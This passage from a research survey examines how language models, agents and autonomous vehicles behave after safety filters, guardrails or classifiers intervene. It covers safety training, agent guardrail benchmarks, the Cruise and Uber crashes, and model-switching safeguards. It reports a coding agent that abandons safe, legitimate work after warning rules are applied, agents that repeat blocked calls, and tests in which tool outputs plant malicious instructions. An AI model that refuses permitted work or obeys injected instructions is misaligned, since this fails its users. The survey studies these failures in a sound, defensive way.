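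These results are encouraging for reasoning tasks but less reassuring for safety. Recovery here means the model detects the foreign text and returns to what it was doing. If a filter has just removed the start of a harmful answer, the model may resume that answer and the filter will have to intervene again, as with the drone that kept pushing against its limit. To avoid this, the model needs to have learned to continue with something other than the harmful answer.

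### Training that anticipates the intervention

Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models with reinforcement learning, rewarding every program that the TypeScript filter would accept. The table shows the share of correct programs on two sets of problems.

| Model and problem set | Original, no filter | Original, with filter | Fine-tuned, no filter | Fine-tuned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
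| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 50.4% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 76.3% |

Fine-tuning recovered more than half of the loss for the larger model, but the gap narrowed for the smaller one mainly because its performance without the filter got worse. The reward depended only on passing the filter, so a program that passed but gave wrong answers received the same reward as a correct one.

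*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains models with the mask in place. The model generates several masked outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. An output scores well if the frozen copy assigns it a high probability and could reconstruct the input from it. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models beat the original models under the same mask in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average.

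It is unclear how much of this gain comes from learning to work with the mask, because the original models had no extra training on these tasks. Searching through several possible outputs also recovered part of the loss without any training, and on one task it outperformed the trained models. Tuccio and colleagues note that changing the grammar requires new training. The trained models therefore depend on one filter, as those in the reinforcement learning experiments did.

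The best-known approach for safety is to train on *recovery examples*. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. A model that got past those tokens tended to continue as if it had never had that training. The researchers therefore added training examples that begin as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. Ordinary safety training hardly covers replies that have begun this way. The added examples taught the model to recover from them, much as the disturbed demonstrations taught a drone to steer away from obstacles.

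In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to output a special marker when a reply has become unsafe. The program then discards the reply up to the marker, and the model starts again. This lowered one model's share of unsafe replies from 6.1% to 1.5% without making the model less helpful.

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines recovery examples with a filter for models that take images and text as input. Before each token, a small detector uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the reply is about to become unsafe. If so, it switches on an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, from the next token onward. Ma and colleagues trained the adapter on harmless openings of replies that were about to turn harmful, each followed by a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe ending. The adapter stays on for a fixed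 number of tokens, and the count restarts if the detector triggers again.

The adapter has thus been trained on the situation in which it takes over, but the main model has not been trained to resume afterwards, because its weights stay frozen. Once the adapter switches off, the main model continues a text that the adapter partly wrote. A clear refusal is probably easy to continue, since ordinary safety training contains many of them. If the adapter switches off too early, however, the reply could drift back, which may be why Ma and colleagues let the detector keep the adapter on for longer.

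Developers can also prepare a model for activation steering. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer harmless requests nearly the same way with steering as without it. When they then steered the model at deployment, it stayed almost as helpful as the original.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to choosing among whole replies. Many systems generate several replies and show the user the one with the highest score. Suppose one model's replies always score 6 points, while another's score 9 points 40% of the time and 3 points otherwise. With a single reply, the first model is better, averaging 6 points against 5.4. If the system picks the best of four, the second model averages 8.2 and the first still gets 6, so training to maximize the average score of a single reply selects the wrong model.

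Balashankar and colleagues prove that developers can correct for this by transforming the reward during training. Their method converts each reply's score into a rank among the original model's replies to the same prompt, then reshapes the ranks to suit the selection procedure, for example by giving extra weight to the very best replies. This raised the selected replies' win rate against a comparison model's replies by up to 3 to 8%.

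### Classifiers that stop the answer

A classifier that can only stop a reply needs none of this preparation, but it stops some harmless replies and uses extra computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) check both the user's request and the reply, and can halt a reply while the model is still writing it. In tests on real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests, and the use of computing power rose by 23.7%.

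The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that evaluates replies in the context of the whole conversation. To save computing power, a lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier that examined every exchange in full.

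Part of this saving comes from reusing the main model's computation. Krishna and colleagues compared several designs on the same tasks and found that a separate classifier as large as the main model doubled the computation, while small networks that read the main model's internal activations added less than 1%. They measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one. For one main model, the best small network scored 0.93 on unsafe replies, compared with 0.91 for the full-size classifier and 0.90 for a separate classifier about as small as the network. On detecting invented facts in summaries, the best small network and the full-size classifier both scored 0.88, and the small separate classifier scored 0.61.

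Safety training adds no computation when the model runs, but it can affect every answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) found that reasoning models became worse at reasoning after being trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, direct refusals made the models safest but reduced their accuracy most, while training on safe answers with worked reasoning reduced accuracy less and gave less protection.

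Xue and Mirzasoleiman replied in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) that much of this loss is avoidable. They confined the safety training to a small adapter instead of changing all the model's weights. The models became about as safe as they did with full training, with little or no loss of reasoning ability. The size of the loss therefore depends on the training method, and comparing a classifier with a badly trained model would overstate the classifier's advantage.

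A more lasting advantage of separate classifiers is that they are easy to update. Krishna and colleagues point out that a model with safety built into its main weights has to be retrained instead. But if the classifier rewrites replies or guides them token by token, each update can create unfamiliar text, and the developers would have to test the classifier and model together again.

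## Experiments with language-model agents: what happens after an action is blocked

When a guardrail blocks an agent's tool call, such as a request to refund an order, the agent usually reads a refusal instead of the call's result and chooses its next step from there.

A blocked call never runs, so the order and the customer's account don't change. A robot pushed aside by a filter must continue from a new position, but for the agent only the context changes, which now includes the rejected call and the refusal. An agent that encountered few such refusals in training may respond badly, for example by repeating the call or abandoning the task.

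### What the agent reads next

Guardrails respond to a forbidden call in four main ways:

- A bare denial tells the agent only that the call did not run.
- A denial with reasons names the broken rule and often adds a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the refund.
- A correction asks the agent to revise its plan, or offers a permitted call in place of the forbidden one.
- Termination ends the run, much as a classifier can stop an answer.

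Many systems combine these, allowing a few revisions before they end the run.

### Three ways to lose a task

An agent may complete fewer tasks with a guardrail for three reasons. The guardrail may block a call that the rules permit. The task may be impossible to complete without breaking the rules. Or the guardrail may correctly block a call, and the agent may then fail to finish the task even though a permitted way remains. Only this third problem, poor continuation, can result from distribution shift, and it may instead occur because the agent lacks information about what the guardrail will accept.

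A success rate combines all three. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of tasks that the rules made impossible. LeanGuard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. In one test, the agents were allowed to read records but not change them, and their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

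Sankar and colleagues examined the 1,918 cases in which an agent succeeded without the guardrail and failed with it. In 992 of them, the guardrail first intervened by refusing to register a patient. In another 810, it first blocked some other change the agent had no permission to make. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%. The overall drop is therefore due to the permissions and is very weak evidence of how well agents continue after a refusal.

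### Bare denials compared with reasons

The main LeanGuard experiment used τ²-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a phone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks in three settings. The table shows the share of tasks they completed.

| Model | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
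| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Denials without reasons lowered success by 3.8 percentage points. If they had no effect, a drop at least that large would appear less than 1% of the time. When denials came with reasons, success fell by 1.8 points, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about a fifth of the time.

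The comparison between the two kinds of denial is more useful because both settings used the same rules, so wrong blocks and impossible tasks should have reduced performance by about the same amount in each. The difference of 2.0 points is therefore an estimate of how much better the agents continued when they had reasons. The estimate is rough because chance alone would produce a difference of this size about 13% of the time.

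Results varied widely between models. When denials came with reasons, the 2B model's completion rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than without a guardrail, and the 27B model's was 6.5 points lower. The reasons probably didn't cause the 27B model's poor result. It failed 43 tasks in the run with reasons that it solved in the run with bare denials, but in 35 of those failures it never received a denial, so it saw no reasons. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, and the simulated customer's replies varied between runs.

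Giving reasons for a denial changed what agents tried next. After a denial without reasons, they repeated the same call and were denied again 30% of the time, compared with 22% after a denial with reasons. The 2B model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when denials came without reasons, and 144 blocked calls for 104 actions when they came with reasons.

Repeating a blocked call resembles the chattering of a drone that keeps pushing against its limit. One intervention leads to another, as in compounding error, but a repeated call may waste only a few steps. Sankar and colleagues don't report whether agents became more likely to make new mistakes as denials accumulated.

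After a denial, agents rarely met the missing requirement and then completed the action. They recovered in this way for 5.5% of denied actions when the denial gave no reason and 9.1% when it gave one. About three-quarters of recovered actions belonged to tasks that the agent solved. When a run included a denial but no recovery, the agent solved the task only about 35% of the time.

These recovery rates make the agents look worse than they were, because some actions should not go ahead at all. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what the agent needed to do:

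| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use a tool that belonged to the agent, not the customer | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the details of the call | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Drop the action, because it was already done | 191 |
| Drop the action, because the rules forbade it | 153 |

So in about a fifth of cases, the right response was to give up on the action. Sankar and colleagues also tested whether a program could find a permitted replacement for each of the 252 calls with wrong details. It found one for 88, usually a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so no agent received these corrections, and their effect on task success is unknown.

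Mistaken blocks may also explain part of the lost success. When blocks came with reasons, success fell by 7.9 points in the retail tasks but rose by about 2.5 points in both the airline and the telecom tasks. The LeanGuard retail rule that agents broke most often allowed only one modification per order, which was stricter than the shop's own policy. Some customers may have needed a second modification, though many of the blocked calls were probably repeats of a change already made.

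In a further test, the 4B model attempted each of 100 tasks four times. In retail, success fell from 86.9% to 75.0% with LeanGuard and reasons for its denials, a drop of 19 successes in 160 runs. Only 37 of those runs included a denial. If the denials caused the whole drop, they led to failure in about half of the runs where they occurred, but the test does not show whether the blocks themselves or the agent's responses to them caused the failures.

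### Abandoning work that was still safe

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2027) describes a guardrail that adds written rules to a coding agent's context before the agent acts, but never blocks a call. One rule is not to change a failing test just to make it pass. Dai and Wang derived the rules from 461 records of earlier failures and tested them on 100 new tasks, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task combined legitimate work with one problem step, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without.

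The rules helped overall. Fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, and runs with abnormal behaviour, such as editing unrelated files, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But three reviewers judged that the rules had kept the agent from doing some harmless work in 55 of the 300 runs. In 29 of these, the rules had also prevented an abnormal action.

Dai and Wang attribute this to the agent giving up too early. After a rule applied to one step, it sometimes abandoned other steps that were still safe and possible. The reviewers found that it refused or skipped legitimate work in 58 runs with the rules and in none without them.

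The guardrail didn't intercept anything, so the agent was free to do the remaining work. This is stronger evidence of poor continuation than a drop in success after blocked calls. It still doesn't establish distribution shift, because a model that reads a list of warnings may become too cautious even in a familiar situation. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules. The share of runs in which the agent finished all the feasible harmless work fell from 49% to 42%, which could be due to chance.

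### Correct blocks and wrong blocks

What happens after a block may depend heavily on whether the block was correct. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, followed agents after a guardrail called AttriGuard blocked an action they proposed. In 13 cases, the user had not authorised the blocked action, and in 12 of these the agent went on to achieve what the user had authorised. AttriGuard blocked an authorised action in another nine cases, and the agent failed to achieve the authorised outcome in all nine.

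After a correct block, the authorised action was still available, and the agents nearly always went on to take it despite the refusal in their context. A wrong block removed the authorised action and may have left no other way to complete the task. The nine losses are therefore weak evidence that the agents continued badly after a block.

The sample is small, however. The 22 blocks come from 14 tasks, each run five times in the same setting, so several may be repeats of one situation. If the pattern holds more widely, developers would gain more from reducing wrong blocks than from teaching agents to cope with blocked actions.

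### Revised plans and retry limits

A guardrail that can only allow or refuse actions poorly handles a legitimate task with one unsafe step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, present TRIAD, whose guardrail model can also send a plan back for an update. The agent receives an explanation of the problem and revises its plan, which the guardrail then checks. TRIAD allows up to three updates at each step.

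The explanation goes into a temporary context. When the guardrail accepts a plan, only that plan and its result enter the permanent history. The agent's later steps therefore start from a history without rejected plans, which is probably closer to what it saw in training.

Agents rarely needed all three updates. Of 1,885 requests for an update, 93.4% led to a final decision after one revision, and 2.5% reached the limit. But a final decision could be a refusal, so these figures don't show how often the agent completed its task.

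Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on legitimate tasks in which a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. The table gives averages over four agents. The untrained and trained guardrails started from the same language model and worked within the same loop.

| Guardrail | Legitimate tasks completed | Refusals | Malicious instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
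| TRIAD, untrained guardrail | 26.5% | 53.2% | 5.4% |
| TRIAD, trained guardrail | 72.7% | 16.1% | 7.8% |

The untrained guardrail tended to refuse the whole task, which ended the run. The trained one more often asked for a revision, and the agents usually went on to complete the task. Much of the success lost with the untrained guardrail therefore came from ending runs that the agents could have continued. However, the trained guardrail also let malicious instructions through slightly more often.

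*ToolSafe* (2026) reports that guardrail feedback improved both safety and the completion of harmless tasks. Other tests suggest that its effect depends on the setting. When Sun and colleagues ran ToolSafe with the Kimi-2.5 model on the tasks with malicious instructions, completion fell from 57.7% to about 10%. With TRIAD's trained guardrail, the same model completed 75.1%. Sun and colleagues note that ToolSafe gives the agent a generic hint to try safer tools, while TRIAD explains what is wrong with the plan. On Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tasks, which had no planted instructions, ToolSafe lowered average success only slightly, from 72.7% to 71.6%.

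A retry limit prevents an agent from proposing forbidden actions forever, but it can also end a run that would have succeeded. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this with an agent that operates a desktop computer. When the guardrail blocked an action, it gave its reason, and the agent could make up to two more proposals. If the guardrail rejected those too, the run ended. All 45 tasks had a safe solution, and the agent could complete the original versions without the added hazards, which largely rules out impossible tasks as a reason for failure.

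The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely both with and without the guardrail. With the guardrail, unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and two of the 45 runs (4.4%) ended at the retry limit. Without it, one of those two had been unsafe and the other safe. A third run changed from unsafe to safe. Because so few outcomes changed, the unchanged success rate is weak evidence of how the agent responds to being blocked. The guardrail's main weakness was that most of the unsafe runs remained unsafe.

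Feedback can also raise success rates when the guardrail checks for mistakes that would spoil the task anyway. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails that check for missing details, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. The agent receives feedback and can retry up to a set limit, after which the system blocks the call and alerts a person. These guardrails rescued 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The filter and the task favoured the same behaviour, as in the game of Snake, so this result may not carry over to rules that restrict how an agent can reach its goal.

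### A study that found no measurable cost

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) found that checking tool calls did not reduce task completion. They ran four models on 400 scenarios in each of several settings. The models completed 70.2% of tasks with no guardrail, 70.8% with a check before each tool call, and 71.3% when they could also revise a blocked plan. Unsafe executions fell from 10.6% of runs without a guardrail to 7.1% with the check and revision. One chart shows task completion at 34–38% instead of about 70%, but also with little change between settings.

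This is good evidence that a guardrail can have little effect on overall task completion, but it is a weak test of what happens after a block. Agents revised their plans only 31 times in 1,600 runs. Even if every one of those runs had failed as a result, completion would have fallen by at most 1.9 points. That drop would be too small to detect reliably with this many runs, because chance alone can shift the difference between two settings by about 3 points in either direction. More reassuringly, none of the 31 revisions replaced one unsafe call with another.

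Changing written answers had greater drawbacks. Verma and colleagues separately tested 426 answers that fell below their standard for responsible AI, which covers qualities such as safety, privacy and reliability. When a different, safety-tuned model rewrote the answers, 96.9% met the standard, but their average usefulness fell by 22.3%, from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. When the original model revised its own answers using feedback, average usefulness was 4.78, but only 60.3% met the standard.

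No agent had to continue from these answers, so the drop in usefulness came directly from the replacement text, not from distribution shift. Usefulness could drop further if an agent had to keep working from such a rewrite, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Separating poor continuation from the other causes

Since a blocked call leaves the outside world unchanged, researchers could measure the effect of a refusal more directly than these studies do. They could copy a run at its first blocked call. In one copy, the agent would read the refusal and continue. In the other, the program would discard the call without telling the agent and let it propose again until the guardrail accepted an action.

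The two copies would start from the same situation, with the same rules and permitted ways to finish. Only the text in the agent's context would differ, much as only the memory differed in the drone's hidden-state transplant. If the agent did worse after reading the refusal, reading it would be the cause. Counting later denials in both copies would also show whether one intervention makes others more likely. In the silent version, an agent could get stuck proposing the same call, so the test would need to limit attempts and report how often agents reached the limit.

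None of the studies above made this comparison. The two LeanGuard settings come closest, but their runs could diverge before the first denial. Reasons for a denial also give the agent useful information as well as different text.

### Training agents with the guardrail in place

Agents could also learn to handle refusals by encountering them in training. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent this way in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, although their software enforces correct tool use more than safety. It rejects calls with invalid details and any identical call made for the third time, and returns corrective feedback in both cases. The software was in place throughout the agent's reinforcement learning, so the agent could learn what to do after a rejection.

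Reviewers' software flagged 8.6% of the finished agent's answers for unsupported or incorrect claims, compared with 68.6% for the original model. In a live trial, 80.8% of the agent's conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the older scripted bot. The training also rewarded accurate and complete answers, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. Stoianov and colleagues did not train a version without the rejections, so it is unknown how much the rejections contributed.

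TRIAD instead trains the guardrail to give feedback that existing agents can use. Developers don't need access to the agent's weights, so the method is practical for agents built on another company's model. With the same agent, a better-trained guardrail raised the share of tasks completed from 26.5% to 72.7%.

None of these studies trains the same agent with and without guardrail feedback and then tests both versions behind the guardrail, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did for the drone. Such an experiment would also need a test with an unfamiliar guardrail, to show whether the agent had learned a general way to continue after a refusal or only habits that suit the guardrail it trained with.

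## Records of deployed systems

Experimenters can run the same policy with and without a filter, but a deployed system gets only one run. Accident reports and product documents can therefore show that a safety response and a learned system worked badly together, but they seldom show how often that happens or what would have happened without the safety response.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why.

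Before the impact, the taxi correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to a summary of Exponent's findings in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It also detected that the other car had hit her, but it had slowed only slightly by the time it reached her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She then dropped out of view of the taxi's laser-based object detection.

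The taxi stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while the woman was pinned underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her. Exponent traced the decision to three errors, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position.

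Pulling over makes sense after a light side impact because it takes the car out of traffic. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that the taxi should have stayed where it was. In the safety-filter terms used earlier, the monitor misclassified the situation and selected the wrong fallback. Moving the car also depends on knowing what is around and under it, much more than standing still does.

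The situation was rare for the driving system, but there is no sign that it made the decision to pull over. Cruise attributed that decision to a separate Collision Detection Subsystem. Cruise told NHTSA that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The subsystem's developers had probably not prepared it for that situation. Calling the situation out-of-distribution would require knowing which collisions they had used to build and test the subsystem, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* gives no cause for the defect.

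None of the three routes to unfamiliar input fits this case well. The intervention itself was the mistake, not something the driving policy did afterwards in an unfamiliar place. No override left the policy's memory at odds with what the car had done. The pullover had an unusual effect because a person was under the car, not because a filter had changed the command.

In this case, it is unusually clear that the taxi would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed still after hitting her. It is much less clear whether pulling over is a bad response in general, because that depends on how many second crashes it prevents. The recall covered all 950 vehicles running the software, so that figure does not measure how often the software failed.

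The company also controlled much of the evidence. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from the report of an investigation that Cruise commissioned, and the report's 86-page technical part is redacted. At first, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said it did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging.

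### The braking system that Uber switched off

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking system, City Safety. It worked when a person was driving, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was in control because Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber relied on an attentive human operator to step in if its system failed.

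According to KQED's report on the preliminary findings, Uber's system detected the woman about six seconds before the impact but did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before. In between, it kept reclassifying her. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the path she had taken, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression. It held back extreme manoeuvres to reduce false alarms, but it also delayed the car's response to a real emergency.

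This case shows that designers may remove a safety layer because it interacts badly with the main system. Uber was concerned about interference between sensors, and there is no indication that Volvo's braking had led Uber's driving software into unfamiliar situations. Removing the layer left the human operator as the main protection against a missed hazard. The case doesn't show a late constraint causing distribution shift, since the added safety layer was off. The lost path resembles the memory problem, but reclassification caused the loss, not an override.

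### Switching a conversation to another model

Some language-model products switch a conversation to a different model when a safety classifier flags it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Anthropic told users whenever this switch happened and called switching a far better experience than an outright refusal.

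Software that uses Fable through Anthropic's programming interface receives a refusal unless its developers have set up a fallback model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens if they have and a classifier stops a reply that is already appearing on the user's screen:

1. The system passes the text written so far to the fallback model, without the first model's reasoning or its tool calls.
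2. The fallback model continues from that text.
3. Later requests in the conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

The fallback model therefore starts partway through a text it didn't write, which is the first route to unfamiliar input. The harm may be small, because von Recum and colleagues found that capable models had little trouble continuing another model's reasoning. The fallback model also lacks the reasoning behind the earlier text, which is closer to the memory problem and resembles the resets in the drone experiments.

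If the software waits for the complete reply instead of displaying it as it appears, the system discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over. Anthropic could use this difference to measure the effect of continuing another model's text. It would need to stop replies at the same point, have the fallback model continue half of them and start the other half over, and compare the results.

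Switching models can also cause repeated interventions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users that switching back to Fable may trigger the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files and search results, so an agent can trigger one by opening a document. These repeats happen because the same text is still present, not because the model is making more mistakes, though they look like chattering. Staying with the fallback model avoids most of them. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

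OpenAI's system returns control to the original model sooner. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moves sensitive or emotional conversations to a model designed to handle them with more care. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch is temporary and applies message by message. The original model can therefore return at the next message, with the other model's reply in its context. The published descriptions don't indicate whether its responses are worse afterwards.

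### False alarms and quality after a switch

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes correct triggers, so it is not a false-alarm rate. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related switches by about 85%, but this relative figure does not give a false-alarm rate either. When Anthropic introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not say by how much.

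OpenAI likewise warns that its classifiers may affect legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer substandard responses in sensitive conversations, but that reduction came from improving the default model, not from switching to another one. None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate or measures the quality of real conversations after a switch.

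Outside testers provide some indirect evidence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives results from the testing company Vals AI on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had stopped, and 55.56% when those questions counted as failures. The difference, about 38% of the set, is the share of questions that the classifiers stopped and Opus answered correctly. Fable answered about 56% correctly itself, so the classifiers stopped at most about 44%, and Opus was right on at least about 85% of the questions it received.

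Exam questions are presumably harmless, so the classifier, which Anthropic had deliberately made broad, had a very high rate of false alarms on this one kind of material. The false alarms did little damage to the answers, but each question stood alone, and Opus didn't have to continue work that Fable had begun.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a better test because its tasks are longer: it gives agents professional work that can take experts days or weeks. Fable completed 22.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 15.8%. According to The Batch, the completion rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable did alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus, sometimes partway through.

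The 17.6% is slightly above the 15.8% Opus achieved alone on all the tasks, so there is no sign here that taking over partway did harm. But the switched tasks may have been easier or harder than average, so a fairer comparison would use Opus's own results on those tasks. The share of switched tasks is also uncertain. The Batch gives about 35%, while the three pass rates for Fable fit a share of about 15%. With 152 tasks in the public set, the difference between Opus's two pass rates is one task at most.

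Two other benchmarks allow a rough check on whether a switch lowers performance more than using a weaker model would explain. R&D World (2026) gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. The company Mercor tested Fable on its software-engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, in June and again after Anthropic added the stricter cybersecurity classifier (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026; Mercor, *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*).

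The last column of the table shows how many tasks Opus would have had to do from start to finish, at its usual success rate, to account for the whole loss.

| Benchmark | Fewer or looser safeguards | Fable 5 with stricter safeguards | Opus 4.8 alone | Share of tasks done by Opus that would explain the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 70% |
| APEX-SWE, all tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% | 45.3% | 53% |
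| APEX-SWE, debugging tasks only | 69.7% | 50.3% | about 44% | 74% |

These shares are high. If the classifiers switched fewer tasks than this, something else must have added to the loss. Opus may have done worse when it took over partway through, or it may be especially weak at the kinds of tasks the classifiers flag. The published results don't include the actual shares, so they don't show whether anything else contributed. The scores are also imprecise. Terminal-Bench has only about 100 tasks, so its loss is about four tasks, and Mercor gives a margin of 6.2 points either way for its June score.

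Mercor also found almost no change on a benchmark of legal, banking and consulting work, where Fable scored 43.6% before the new classifier and 43.3% after. Mercor concluded that the classifier doesn't affect such work. But Opus had scored 42.5% on the benchmark in June, so the score would have fallen by only about half a point even if Opus had taken over half the tasks. The result therefore shows only that any switches to Opus did no serious damage.

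### Interventions that outsiders cannot count

Testers could make these estimates only because Anthropic disclosed the switches. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they still had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal arrives as a normal response, so monitoring that looks for errors will miss it. It advises them to log every refusal and switch.

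Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes Anthropic's plan to make Fable less effective at requests related to developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. If it had stayed hidden, a user who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model or the safeguard was the cause.

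Complete logs would show how often interventions happen and how often one follows another, but not how the same conversation would have gone without the intervention. Anthropic is in a good position to find out, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model. It could take conversations that a classifier had stopped by mistake, rerun them on Mythos from the point where the fallback model took over, and compare the results with the fallback model's output.
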